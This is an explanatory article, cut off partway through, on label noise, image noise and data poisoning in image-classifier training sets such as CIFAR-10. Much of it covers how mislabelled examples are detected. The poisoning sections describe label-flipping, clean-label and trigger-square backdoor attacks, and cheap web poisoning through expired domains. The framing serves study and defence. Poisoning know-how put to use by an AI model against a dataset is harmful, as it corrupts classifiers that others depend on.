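# Annotation Errors, Random Image Noise and Data Poisoning in Image Classifier Training Sets

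## Three ways a training image can be wrong

An image classifier is a computer program that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "truck", "deer" or "cat". To build one, programmers collect a training set, a large number of pictures each paired with a label, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program until its answers mostly match the labels. Training sets run from thousands of pictures to hundreds of millions, too many for anyone to check one by one, so some of the pairs are wrong. A pair can be wrong by accident or because somebody wanted the finished program to fail.

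Researchers write a picture as x and its label as y, and call the pair (x, y) an example. x is a grid of numbers that give the colour of each pixel, and y is an entry in the list of classes. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes that include trucks, automobiles, deer, cats and dogs. The training set has 50,000 of the photographs and the test set has the other 10,000.

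The classifiers in this research are mostly neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers. Training runs the pictures through the network in small batches, measures how far its answers are from the labels, and shifts the numbers so that the gap shrinks. It then repeats this, often for hundreds of passes over the whole set. Theorists work with a cleaner version called empirical risk minimisation. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, defines it as a search: among all the rules h that the program could follow, find the one with the smallest share of disagreements with the m training labels,

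(1/m) × (number of examples for which h(x) ≠ y).

This expression does not depend on whether a label is true. If a photograph of a truck is labelled "deer", the answer "truck" counts as an error, and training pushes the network towards answering "deer".

The network is tested on pictures that were not used in training, and its accuracy is the share it classifies correctly. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the pictures given to the finished classifier and leaves the training set alone. Evasion attacks are a separate subject with their own literature.

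### Accidents to the label, accidents to the picture, and tampering

The label can be wrong while the picture is fine. If a person or labelling software mislabels an image by accident, the mistake is an annotation error. Researchers treat such errors across a whole training set as a random process with a rate and a pattern, called label noise. *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (Frénay and Kabán, 2014) lists the usual origins: data too poor to label reliably, a mistake by an expert, a subjective judgement on which experts disagree, or a slip in recording or transmitting the label.

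An image can also be damaged while its label stays correct, which is called input noise. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) sorts such damage into families. The most important for ordinary photographs are pixel noise (random speckle or isolated faulty pixels), blur (poor focus, or movement of the camera or subject) and digital artefacts, such as those from heavy JPEG compression. All of them degrade the image without changing what it shows, so a grainy photograph of a truck is still correctly labelled "truck".

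These two accidents are connected when the damage comes before labelling, because the annotator sees a damaged picture and may get the label wrong. Islam and colleagues show a photograph of a dog that loses contrast until the fur and snout disappear and little but a silhouette remains, which an annotator could plausibly label "cat". Damage that comes after labelling, such as from compressing the files to save disk space, doesn't affect the label's accuracy.

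In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately alters the images, labels or both in a limited number of training examples to change what the trained model does. The poison budget is the maximum number or share of training examples that the attacker can alter or add.

Diochnos separates noise from poisoning with a test that does not require guessing at anyone's state of mind. Noise arises during data generation. As each example comes into being, something like a coin toss decides whether it is open to corruption; there is no quota of corruptions, and nobody selects where they fall. A poisoner has a budget, set in advance, and picks the examples to spend it on. (Diochnos writes about problems with only two classes, but the distinction carries over to ten.)

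Suppose chance corrupts each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels with probability 3%. About 1,500 labels will then be wrong, though the count will usually vary by up to 80 either way. The 5,000 trucks will get about 150 of those errors, and if every wrong class is equally likely, about 17 trucks will be labelled "deer". A poisoner who can change 1,500 labels, the limit that Dey and Islam (2026) set for their attacker in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, can use all of them to label trucks as deer.

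Malicious intent and control over which examples are corrupted usually go together, but not always. Diochnos's noise models include malicious classification noise, in which chance decides which examples are open to corruption and an adversary then decides their labels. (In a harsher version, the adversary can replace the picture too, and theorists have proved strict limits on learning in that case.) A hostile crowd worker would fit the description if the platform hands out photographs at random and the worker mislabels some of them. The damage is deliberate, but by Diochnos's test it is noise because the worker cannot pick the photographs. An older model is called "nasty noise", but Diochnos counts it as poisoning because its adversary looks over the whole training set and selects which examples to replace. Whether someone chose the examples is probably more useful for predicting harm than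 whether they meant harm, because random errors and errors aimed at one class can have very different effects at the same count.

### Patterns of label noise

Frénay and Kabán divide label noise according to what the chance of an error depends on.

It may depend on nothing, in which case the noise is *completely at random*. The version that most experiments use is symmetric noise. Write y for the true label, ỹ for the label in the training set, K for the number of classes and δ for the error rate. Then

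P(ỹ = j | y = i) = 1 − δ if j = i, and δ/(K − 1) if j ≠ i.

With ten classes and δ = 0.18, an image of a truck has an 82% chance of keeping its correct label and a 2% chance of getting each of the nine wrong ones.

The chance of an error may instead depend on the true class. Researchers then need a table of probabilities called the transition matrix T, whose entry T_ij is the chance that a picture of class i carries the label j. The row for trucks might have 0.8 under "truck", 0.2 under "automobile" and zeros elsewhere, while frogs are never mislabeled. Truck to automobile is one of the standard label flips on CIFAR-10. *Drainage* (2025) uses it along with bird to airplane, deer to horse and cat to dog. According to *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), the rationale is that people may mistake a truck for an automobile in such low-resolution pictures.

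Lastly, the chance of an error may depend on the individual picture as well as its class. The probability is then P(ỹ | x, y), and two pictures of trucks can have different chances of being mislabelled. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is easier to mislabel than a clear one. Damage to a picture before labelling produces this pattern. In 2014 Frénay and Kabán thought it unclear which pattern was most realistic. Islam and colleagues now treat picture-dependent noise as the realistic case, on the reasonable ground that hard pictures are mislabelled more often than easy ones.

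The same name can refer to different kinds of noise in different papers. Frénay and Kabán call class-dependent noise "at random" and picture-dependent noise "not at random". Diochnos calls both "at random" and reserves "not at random" for adversarial noise. The terms "class-dependent" and "picture-dependent" are safer.

The pattern of label errors also does not show whether the errors were deliberate. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* presents symmetric noise, which looks like the most innocent kind, as a model of annotators who maliciously assign labels at random.

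### What a poisoner wants and what a poisoner can touch

An *availability attack* aims to make a classifier useless by lowering its accuracy on all or most test pictures. The name comes from the taxonomy of the US standards agency, NIST (2025). *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), calls the same attack "indiscriminate", and *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, calls it "untargeted". Because accuracy falls, ordinary testing will usually show that something is wrong.

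A *targeted attack* aims to make the classifier mislabel one chosen picture, or a few. For example, the attacker may want it to call a particular photograph of a truck a deer. The attacker tampers only with the training set and leaves that photograph untouched. One extra mistake among 10,000 test pictures lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, and the owner's test set may not contain the chosen picture.

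A *backdoor* ties the attacker's label to a trigger, a pattern that the attacker can add to any picture later. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a simple method, which is to stamp a white 3×3-pixel square into the bottom-right corner of some training pictures and change their labels to the target class. The trained model then associates the square with that class. It can behave normally on pictures without the square, so an ordinary test set does not reveal the backdoor. NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control over test pictures as well as training data, since someone has to add the trigger to the test pictures.

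Attackers differ in their access as well as their goals. Some can change *labels only*. Dey and Islam mention crowd workers, who annotate pictures that other people collected, and "teacher" models, whose outputs serve as labels for training another model. An attack that changes only labels is called a label-flipping attack.

Other attackers control *only the pictures*. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes outsiders who place corrupted data on the web and wait for a harvesting program to collect it. This need not take much money. *SAGE* cites work showing that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of some web-scale image collections by buying expired domain names that the collections index. In this kind of attack, called clean-label poisoning, the dataset's owner still assigns the labels, so the attacker has to keep the alterations slight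 enough that the correct label still looks correct.

An attacker who can send finished pairs straight to whoever is assembling the dataset controls *both*.

Limited access rules out fewer of the attacker's goals than one might expect. Dey and Islam study a backdoor created entirely by changing labels, with no trigger in any training image. As NIST explains, an attacker who controls labels can easily carry out a targeted attack by inserting several examples with the wanted label, so researchers mostly study targeted attacks in the clean-label setting. What attackers do also depends on what they know. Cinà and colleagues distinguish attackers who know the training data and the model from those who do not. Attackers without this knowledge typically build a substitute model, craft the poison against it, and rely on the effect carrying over to the real model.

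### One truck, several histories

Take a single clear photograph of a truck, with the label "truck", and put it through each of these faults.

| What happened | Picture | Label | What selects this truck | Aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | clear | truck | – | – |
| An annotator pressed the wrong key | clear | frog | chance, the same for every picture | none |
| An annotator confused two similar classes | clear | automobile | chance, at a rate that depends on the class | none |
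| The camera moved, then an annotator guessed | blurred | automobile | chance, higher for poor pictures | none |
| A sensor fault speckled the picture | speckled | truck | chance | none |
| Label-flipping attack | clear | automobile | the attacker | lower accuracy across the board |
| Clean-label targeted attack | faintly speckled | truck | the attacker | make one chosen photograph of a deer come out as "truck" |
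| Backdoor, with access to both | white square in the corner | deer | the attacker | make pictures with the square come out as "deer" |

A clear truck labeled "automobile" appears twice, once as an honest mistake and once as an attack. The two examples are identical in every pixel, so no one could tell which is which by inspecting only the image and its label. A speckled truck labeled "truck" also appears twice, once with sensor noise and once with an attacker's noise. The pixels may differ, because the attacker calculates the speckle from how a network will respond, but a person looking at one picture would have little evidence of its source. The white square is the easiest to suspect, but a date stamp or a dealer's logo can also appear in the corner of a photograph for innocent reasons.

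### How researchers keep score

Two numbers describe a model trained on suspect data. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that it classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of attacked test pictures that receive the attacker's label. In the notation of Dey and Islam, f is the trained model and T is the operation that adds the trigger, so

clean accuracy = share of all test examples with f(x) = y,

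attack success rate = share of source-class test pictures with f(T(x)) = the target label.

The source class is the class the attacker wants the model to misclassify. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pictures, 100 of them trucks. The model classifies 920 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 92%. Someone then stamps the white square on the 100 trucks, and the model classifies 95 of them as deer, so the attack success rate is 95%.

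The natural comparison is with the rate for a model that never saw a poisoned example. That rate need not be zero, because any classifier may mistake a few of the stamped trucks for deer. Dey and Islam call this rate the clean-label floor. It matters more when the two classes look alike, as dogs and cats do. Dey and Islam stamp only pictures from the source class, whereas *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* stamps pictures from every class except the target, so the two papers' rates are not directly comparable.

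Detectors need different evaluation scores. A detector typically gives each training example a number for how suspicious it is, and the evaluation measures how near the top the bad examples rank. Suppose two of 100 training images are bad. Detector A ranks them fifth and sixth, while detector B ranks them first and twelfth.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen bad picture ranks above a randomly chosen good one. With detector A, each bad picture ranks above 94 of the 98 good ones, so AUROC is 94/98, or 0.96. With detector B, one bad picture ranks above all 98 good ones and the other above 88, an average of 93, so AUROC is 93/98, or 0.95.

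AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) is roughly an average of precision, as *Resolving power* (2023) explains. For each bad example, we calculate what share of the list down to and including that example is bad, then average those shares. Detector A gets 1/5 and 2/6, for an AUPRC of 0.27, and Detector B gets 1/1 and 2/12, for 0.58. B is therefore better on AUPRC, although A is better on AUROC. On a large training set, a random ordering would get about 0.5 on AUROC, but its AUPRC would only be about the share of examples that are bad.

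Many researchers prefer AUPRC when bad examples are rare. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) argues that the ROC plot, the curve whose area is AUROC, can look deceptively good in such cases. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that rarity alone does not make AUPRC the better score. The toy example partly supports each side. A data cleaner with time to inspect one picture should want detector B, which ranks a bad picture first. With time for six, the cleaner would find both bad pictures using detector A but only one using detector B.

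## Annotation errors: what they do to accuracy and how they are found

### How common wrong labels are

Even the datasets that researchers use as reference standards contain wrong labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) covers ten widely used test sets, some of them text or sound, and estimates that on average at least 3.3% of their labels are wrong. An automatic detector called confident learning, explained below, flagged suspicious labels, and people then checked them. The estimate excludes any errors the detector missed. Removing or correcting the errors did not change how the models ranked.

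Training sets are often much worse, because their makers want a lot of labels cheaply. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* lists estimates of 38% wrong labels for Clothing1M, a million pictures of clothes from the web, and 20% for Food-101N, a web collection of food pictures. The same paper introduced CIFAR-10N, a set of human labels for the CIFAR-10 training pictures. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled each picture, for a base payment of three cents per ten pictures. Taking the original CIFAR-10 labels as correct, 17–18% of the workers' labels were wrong. A majority vote of the three cut this to 9%. CIFAR-10N also includes a "worst" set, which uses a wrong label wherever any worker gave one, and 40% of its labels are wrong.

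Other annotators did much better on similar pictures. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) used CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test picture. They drew one label at random for each picture, and only 5.1% of the labels drawn were wrong. So the error rate seems to depend heavily on who labels the pictures and under what conditions.

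### Why random flips do limited harm

Suppose there are two classes and chance flips each training label with probability e, whatever the picture shows. Take a classifier whose true error rate is r. It disagrees with a noisy label in two cases:

- The classifier is wrong and the label is right, which has probability r(1 − e).
- The classifier is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − r)e.

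If both are wrong they agree, because there are only two classes. Adding the two cases gives

disagreement = r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e = e + (1 − 2e)r.

Diochnos traces this result to work by Angluin and Laird in 1988. As long as e is below one half, 1 − 2e is positive, so a classifier with a lower true error rate also has a lower expected disagreement with the noisy labels. If e = 0.2, for example, the expected disagreement is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23 for a classifier with r = 0.05 and 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.26 for one with r = 0.10, both well above the true error rates.

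Noise does narrow the gap between the two classifiers, from 5 percentage points to 3, so a small sample is more likely to rank them wrongly. Diochnos proves a bound in which the number of training examples needed is proportional to 1/(1 − 2e)². Compared with no noise, that is about 2.8 times as many examples at e = 0.2, 25 times at e = 0.4 and 100 times at e = 0.45.

The same calculation applies to symmetric noise with K classes, where a wrong answer matches a wrong label only some of the time. The disagreement is then e + (1 − eK/(K − 1))r. With ten classes, the ranking stays correct until 90% of the labels are wrong, when they carry no information.

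The argument requires the flip rate to be the same for every picture. If it varies, a wrong answer on a picture with flip rate e(x) adds only 1 − 2e(x) to the disagreement, so mistakes on pictures that annotators often mislabel add less. For example, classifier A might err on 10% of pictures, all easy ones that annotators never mislabel, while classifier B errs on 12%, all hard ones that annotators mislabel 40% of the time. A's mistakes add 0.10 to its disagreement with the labels, and B's add 0.12 × 0.2 = 0.024. B therefore looks much better when judged against the labels, even though it is the worse classifier. A perfect classifier would still disagree with the labels less than either, provided that no picture's flip rate reaches one half.

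### A hundred random labels for every clean one

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) gave the best-known demonstration of robustness to random labels in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. Using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes, they kept a fixed set of correctly labelled pictures and added up to 100 randomly labelled ones for each. At 100 to 1, a four-layer convolutional network (a standard design for pictures) still classified 91% of clean test digits correctly.

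This is possible because the correct label still leads when labels are totaled over many pictures. If a picture of a 7 appears once with its correct label and 100 more times with labels drawn at random from the ten digits, it gets on average 11 labels of "7" and ten of each other digit. Chance moves each count by about three, so a lead of one on a single picture is not reliable evidence. But MNIST has roughly 6,000 training pictures of 7s. Over all of them the lead is about 6,000 labels, while chance moves the totals by only a few hundred. A network that finds what the 7s have in common can use that lead.

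Rolnick and colleagues explain the effect on training similarly. Each training step averages the corrections from a batch of images. Corrections from random labels point in many directions and roughly cancel, while those from correct labels add up. Consistent with this, larger batches made their networks more robust to label noise. When they replaced the random labels with a formula for their average effect, which imitates an infinitely large batch, accuracy stopped falling as the noise rose.

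The results on harder datasets were also good for the time. A 101-layer network reached 85% on CIFAR-10 with ten random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a network trained with five random labels per clean one had the true label among its top five guesses 70% of the time. Simple models did worse. A perceptron, which has a single layer, fell to 40% on MNIST with 100 random labels per clean one.

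Wrong labels can still do harm. The experiments added noisy examples without removing clean ones, whereas an annotation error in a real dataset takes the place of a correct label. The number of clean examples mattered a lot. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 noisy labels per clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. The researchers also used the best of several learning rates for each noise level, and they assumed that nobody had chosen the errors deliberately.

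In a test on MNIST with 20 noisy labels per clean one, making the errors favour particular classes had little effect on accuracy until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one.

### Patterns first, exceptions later

Accuracy can be much lower after long training on a fixed dataset. Li and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise for 40 epochs, or passes over the training set. Its test accuracy was 48%. When they removed the labels their detector flagged and trained again, accuracy was 95%.

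This is consistent with the ranking argument, which is about expected disagreement on new images. A large network can memorise its training set, including the wrong labels, until its predictions disagree with almost none of the labels. Low disagreement on the training set is then very weak evidence about true error.

The damage takes time, though, because networks tend to learn what many examples share before they memorise exceptions. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) took 20% to 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and either gave them random labels or replaced them with random pixels that had the same mean and variance as the real data.

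With random labels, accuracy on held-out pictures peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell as it fitted the rest. As accuracy fell, more and more held-out pictures lay so close to a boundary between classes that a change too small to see could alter the network's answer. This suggests that the network was forming contorted boundaries around individual exceptions. One remedy is early stopping, or ending training near the peak. Arpit and colleagues also found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, slowed memorisation without reducing accuracy on real data much.

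Random pictures and random labels behaved differently in another of their experiments. The researchers trained 100 networks from different random starting points for one epoch, then counted how often the networks misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, the networks nearly always classified some examples correctly and others incorrectly, so some are much easier than others. With random pictures, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. This makes sense because grids of random pixels have nothing useful in common, so a network has to memorise each one separately. With random labels, the differences were larger than chance would produce, which suggests that the networks still made some use of patterns that real pictures share.

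In Arpit and colleagues' experiments, both kinds of junk lowered the networks' best accuracy, and more junk lowered it further. But Rolnick and colleagues added images of pure noise to CIFAR-10 and saw no drop. The results probably differ because Arpit and colleagues replaced good examples, while Rolnick and colleagues kept them all.

### What real errors look like

Annotators rarely confuse classes as different as trucks and frogs. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* reports that in CIFAR-10N they confused trucks and automobiles at a rate of about 25–30%, far more often than other pairs, and that most of the remaining errors were spread thinly over the other classes. Mislabeled animals were mostly labeled as other animals. The errors were also asymmetric, as annotators preferred "automobile" to "truck" and "horse" to "deer".

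If the three workers had made mistakes independently at the measured rates, about 44% of pictures would have at least one wrong label. The actual figure is 40%. This small difference suggests that some pictures or classes were difficult for several workers at once, and a majority vote can do little to correct the resulting errors.

The problem is worse in CIFAR-100N, which does the same for a dataset with 100 narrower classes. Here 40% of the labels are wrong. Workers gave about 20% of snakes and worms each other's label. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label is a wrong one. The counting argument fails for these classes, because it requires the true label to be the most common. More data of the same kind would only make a network more confident in the wrong label.

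Web searches produce a different kind of label error. Google researchers built a controlled collection of these errors for *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019), which Jiang and Yang (2020) summarise in *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels*. The Google team searched the web for class names such as "ladybug", and three to five people judged whether each of nearly 213,000 pictures matched its name. The team then swapped mismatched pictures into two clean datasets in known proportions, up to 80%, and made comparison versions with random labels in the same way.

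On Stanford Cars, where the classes are car models, a network trained with 60% web errors reached 66% accuracy, while the same network trained with 60% random labels reached 9%. Web errors do less harm partly because a wrong search result usually resembles the class searched for, and partly because it often belongs to no class in the dataset. For example, a search for "ladybug" may return a fly. If the dataset has no class for flies, labelling the fly a ladybug doesn't teach the network to confuse two of its own classes. Rolnick and colleagues had found something similar on CIFAR-10, where randomly labelled pictures from a different dataset reduced accuracy about half as much as mislabelled pictures from CIFAR-10 itself.

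Realistic errors are not always milder than random ones. Human annotators mislabel pictures that belong to a class on the list. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a network that had memorised its labels reached similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 17% human errors (91.0%) and with 20% symmetric noise (90.6%). Human errors were harder to undo. After the researchers removed the labels their detector flagged and retrained, accuracy rose to 95.6% with human errors and 98.1% with symmetric noise.

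Jiang and Yang also found that networks may not always learn patterns before memorizing errors when the errors come from the web, at least when the classes are as similar as car models. Early stopping may not help in such cases, because a wrong image that resembles its labeled class is itself part of a pattern.

### Using the loss to find errors

Most detectors start from the order of learning. If a network has learned what trucks look like but hasn't yet memorised the exceptions, a truck labelled "deer" will stand out. The usual measure is the loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the label in the training set. A label with p = 0.9 has a loss of 0.1, and one with p = 0.02 has a loss of 3.9. Sorting the training set by loss should therefore put many of the wrong labels near the top, along with hard or unusual pictures whose labels are correct. (Separating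 those two groups is a problem of its own.)

Loss becomes less reliable for finding wrong labels as the classifier memorises them, because memorising a label lowers its loss. On the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10N, Li and colleagues found that loss separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.980 after two epochs. After 40 epochs, when the classifier had memorised 99% of the wrong labels, the AUROC had fallen to 0.757.

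A detector can avoid this problem by using scores from early in training or averaging scores over all epochs. It can also score each picture with a network that never trained on it, as confident learning does.

### Confident learning, step by step

Confident learning (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) estimates how many images of each class carry each wrong label, then uses those estimates to choose which labels to flag. It needs only the labels and a model's predicted probabilities, so it works with any kind of classifier.

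1. **Get held-out probabilities.** Split the training set into, say, four parts. For each part, train a network on the other three and record the probability that it gives to every class for each picture. No picture gets its probabilities from a network that has seen its label.
2. **Set a threshold for each class.** The threshold for "truck" is the average probability of "truck" over all pictures labelled "truck". If the network tends to be overconfident about trucks, the threshold rises to match.
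3. **Fill in the count matrix.** For each picture, find the classes whose probability reaches that class's threshold. If there are several, take the most probable. Add one to the cell whose row is the given label and whose column is the class just found. If no class reaches its threshold, leave the picture out.
4. **Select the suspects.** Cells off the diagonal count suspected errors. The simplest rule flags every picture in those cells.

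Here are nine invented pictures in three classes.

| Picture | Given label | P(truck) | P(automobile) | P(deer) | Counted as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | truck | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | truck |
| 2 | truck | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 | truck |
| 3 | truck | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.00 | automobile |
| 4 | automobile | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 | automobile |
| 5 | automobile | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | automobile |
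| 6 | automobile | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | truck |
| 7 | deer | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | deer |
| 8 | deer | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | deer |
| 9 | deer | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 | – |

The thresholds are (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.40)/3 = 0.70 for "truck", (0.80 + 0.60 + 0.20)/3 = 0.53 for "automobile", and (0.90 + 0.90 + 0.30)/3 = 0.70 for "deer". Picture 3 is labelled "truck", but its 0.60 for "automobile" exceeds that class's threshold of 0.53. Picture 6 is labelled "automobile" but exceeds the threshold for "truck". The network's best guess for picture 9 is "truck", at 0.45, well below the threshold of 0.70. A cruder method that flags every disagreement between guess and label would flag picture 9, but confident learning does not count it.

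| Given label | Looks like truck | Looks like automobile | Looks like deer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| truck | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| automobile | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| deer | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Because one deer picture was not counted, the method scales each row back up to the number of pictures with that label, which turns the 2 in the last row into a 3. It then estimates that two of the nine labels are wrong, with one truck labeled as an automobile and one automobile labeled as a truck. The simple rule flags pictures 3 and 6. For each label, a common variant called pruning by class flags as many pictures as there are estimated errors, starting with those whose given label has the lowest probability. Here it flags the same two pictures.

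Northcutt and colleagues prove that confident learning finds every label error exactly under certain conditions on the predicted probabilities. In ImageNet, they estimated that 645 pictures of missiles are labeled "projectile", and they found two classes for the same thing, a maillot.

The proof assumes class-dependent noise, meaning that the probability of a wrong label depends only on the image's true class. CIFAR-10N shows that human errors violate this assumption, and an attacker who chooses which labels to flip can violate it too.

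### Which detectors miss the fewest errors

Until recently, researchers tended to test a new detector against only one or two older ones. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared about two dozen variants in 17 settings, ten with images and seven with tables of numbers. They had each detector flag as many labels as there were true errors, and scored it by the share of wrong labels it missed. For example, if 10,000 of 50,000 labels are wrong, the detector flags the 10,000 labels it rates most likely to be wrong. Random guessing would miss about 80% of the errors.

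The most reliable detector combined two steps in a new way. It averages the network's probabilities over all epochs of ordinary training, then compares the given label with the most probable other class (the rival). The score, called a logit margin, is ln(p_rival / p_label).

Comparing the label's probability with that of the most probable other class helps when errors fall between similar classes. Suppose two pictures are both labelled "truck" with an average probability of 0.3, so both have a loss of 1.2. For the first, the network gives "automobile" a probability of 0.6, and the margin is ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.7. For the second, it spreads the remaining 0.7 evenly over the other nine classes, at about 0.08 each, and the margin is −1.3. The first picture is probably a mislabelled car, while the second is more likely just a poor picture.

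The table gives the percentage of wrong labels that three detectors missed. The confident learning column is for pruning by class with held-out probabilities.

| Training labels | Share wrong | Loss at last epoch | Confident learning | Averaged margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric noise | 20% | 9.0 | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10, each class flips to one other | 20% | 13.3 | 33.1 | 6.1 |
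| CIFAR-100, each class flips to one other | 20% | 49.3 | 63.1 | 17.7 |
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9% | 33.9 | 37.4 | 23.4 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40% | 15.8 | 16.5 | 12.6 |
| Clothing1M | 38% | 32.3 | 38.4 | 28.4 |
| Food-101N | 19% | 43.8 | 44.7 | 35.1 |

All three methods do well on symmetric noise, with similar results. Errors in most real labels are much harder to find. Even the averaged margin misses 23% of the errors left after a majority vote on CIFAR-10N, and over a third of the errors in Food-101N. On Food-101N, averaging the probabilities and using the plain loss did slightly better, missing 33.1%.

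Confident learning did badly when labels in each class were flipped to only one other class. The comparison fixed the number of images each method flagged as possibly mislabeled, which may have put confident learning at a disadvantage because it normally sets that number itself. Pickler and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using the numbers confident learning set, and the averaged margin still did better.

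They also found that held-out probabilities usually weren't worth the extra training. They suggest this is because each network trains on less data, and because networks trained on different parts may differ in how confident they are, which makes a ranking that combines them less reliable. For a dataset owner who can record predictions during training, averaging them takes less computation and works better. However, the benchmark stopped training near the best accuracy on held-out labels, so most of its networks had not memorised much.

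### Auditing a model that has memorised its errors

Sometimes only the finished network and its training set are available, for instance when one company takes over a model from another. There is no record of early training, and the loss is no longer much help in finding annotation errors. Li and colleagues designed their label-swap audit, published in November 2026, for this case.

The audit uses each example's gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the change that one training step on that example would make to the network. When a network has memorised a wrong label, the gradient is tiny, just as it is for a right label. But the gradient still has a pattern, meaning how much each part of the network would change relative to the others. This pattern depends on both what the picture shows and its label, so a cat labelled "dog" produces one that fits neither cats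 nor dogs.

The method first converts each example's gradient g into a pattern q = |g| / Σ|g|, whose entries add up to one. It then averages the patterns of all examples with the same label to get a typical pattern for each class. An example's margin is how closely its pattern matches the typical pattern of its labelled class, minus the closest match to any other class. The method then relabels the example as that closest other class, recomputes the gradient and the margin, and flags the example if the margin is higher under the new label. No threshold is needed, and the new label serves as a proposed correction.

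The share of examples the audit flags is also an estimate of the share that is mislabeled. The table compares this estimate with that of confident learning on the same 5,000 examples, after 40 epochs of training. Each cell lists the confident learning figure first, then the audit figure.

| Training labels | Truly wrong | Estimate of share wrong | Precision of flags | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
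| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 8.3% | 5.8% / 4.5% | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.989 / 0.958 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 39.4% | 34.3% / 28.9% | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.967 / 0.965 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric noise | 58.4% | 54.9% / 54.8% | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.984 / 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100N | 41.3% | 34.7% / 19.2% | 0.84 / 0.96 | 0.925 / 0.912 |
| Food-101N | 19.2% | 19.8% / 13.1% | 0.46 / 0.74 | 0.891 / 0.876 |

Across 11 noisy settings, the mean AUROC was 0.969 for confident learning and 0.958 for the audit, a difference that was not statistically significant. The audit's flags were more precise, averaging 0.94 against 0.85 for confident learning. But its estimates of the share of wrong labels were less accurate, averaging 74% of the true rate against 93% for confident learning. The two results are linked because the estimate equals the true rate multiplied by recall (the share of wrong labels that the audit flags) and divided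 by precision. On the "worst" labels, recall was 0.72 and precision 0.97, so the estimate was about three quarters of the true rate. A dataset owner should probably treat the estimate as a minimum.

The audit's main advantage is speed. Checking 5,000 examples took 14 seconds, while confident learning needed four more training runs and about 23 minutes. The audit also did better when Li and colleagues moved 40% of the labels in affected classes to one similar class, such as truck to automobile. Its AUROC was 0.992 on CIFAR-10 and 0.935 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.919 and 0.691 for confident learning. This matches what Pickler and colleagues found with different networks, so the evidence that confident learning is weak against one-way or paired confusions is fairly convincing.

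Anyone who saved an early copy of the network hardly needs the audit, because on the "worst" labels the plain loss after two epochs did slightly better than the audit did on the finished network.

When Li and colleagues removed the flagged examples and retrained in the 11 settings, average test accuracy rose from 77.3% to 90.2%. Removing the same number of examples by loss gave 85.8%, and removing those that confident learning flagged gave 90.3%. Removing random examples changed accuracy by less than two points. When all the labels were clean, the audit removed at most 1.2% of the training set, and accuracy barely changed.

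The errors the audit missed were mostly understandable. On CIFAR-100N, it caught 54% of errors between broad groups of classes but only 28% of those within a group, such as one kind of tree labelled as another. On CIFAR-10H, it did worst on the images that people disagreed about.

Damaged images can also make an annotation-error detector inaccurate. Li and colleagues added random pixel noise to held-out CIFAR-10 images without changing the labels. The share of predictions that disagreed with the labels then overstated the true error rate in the training set by 13 to 19 percentage points, and confident learning overstated it by up to 10 points.

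## Random noise and blur in training images

Noise or blur in training images can help a classifier, harm it or barely affect it, even when every label is correct. The effect depends on how much of the subject is still visible and on whether the trained classifier will also be used on noisy or blurred images.

### Common kinds of damage

A cheap sensor or poor light adds a small random error to every pixel. The standard model is additive Gaussian noise,

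x′ = x + n, where each entry of n is an independent draw from N(0, σ²).

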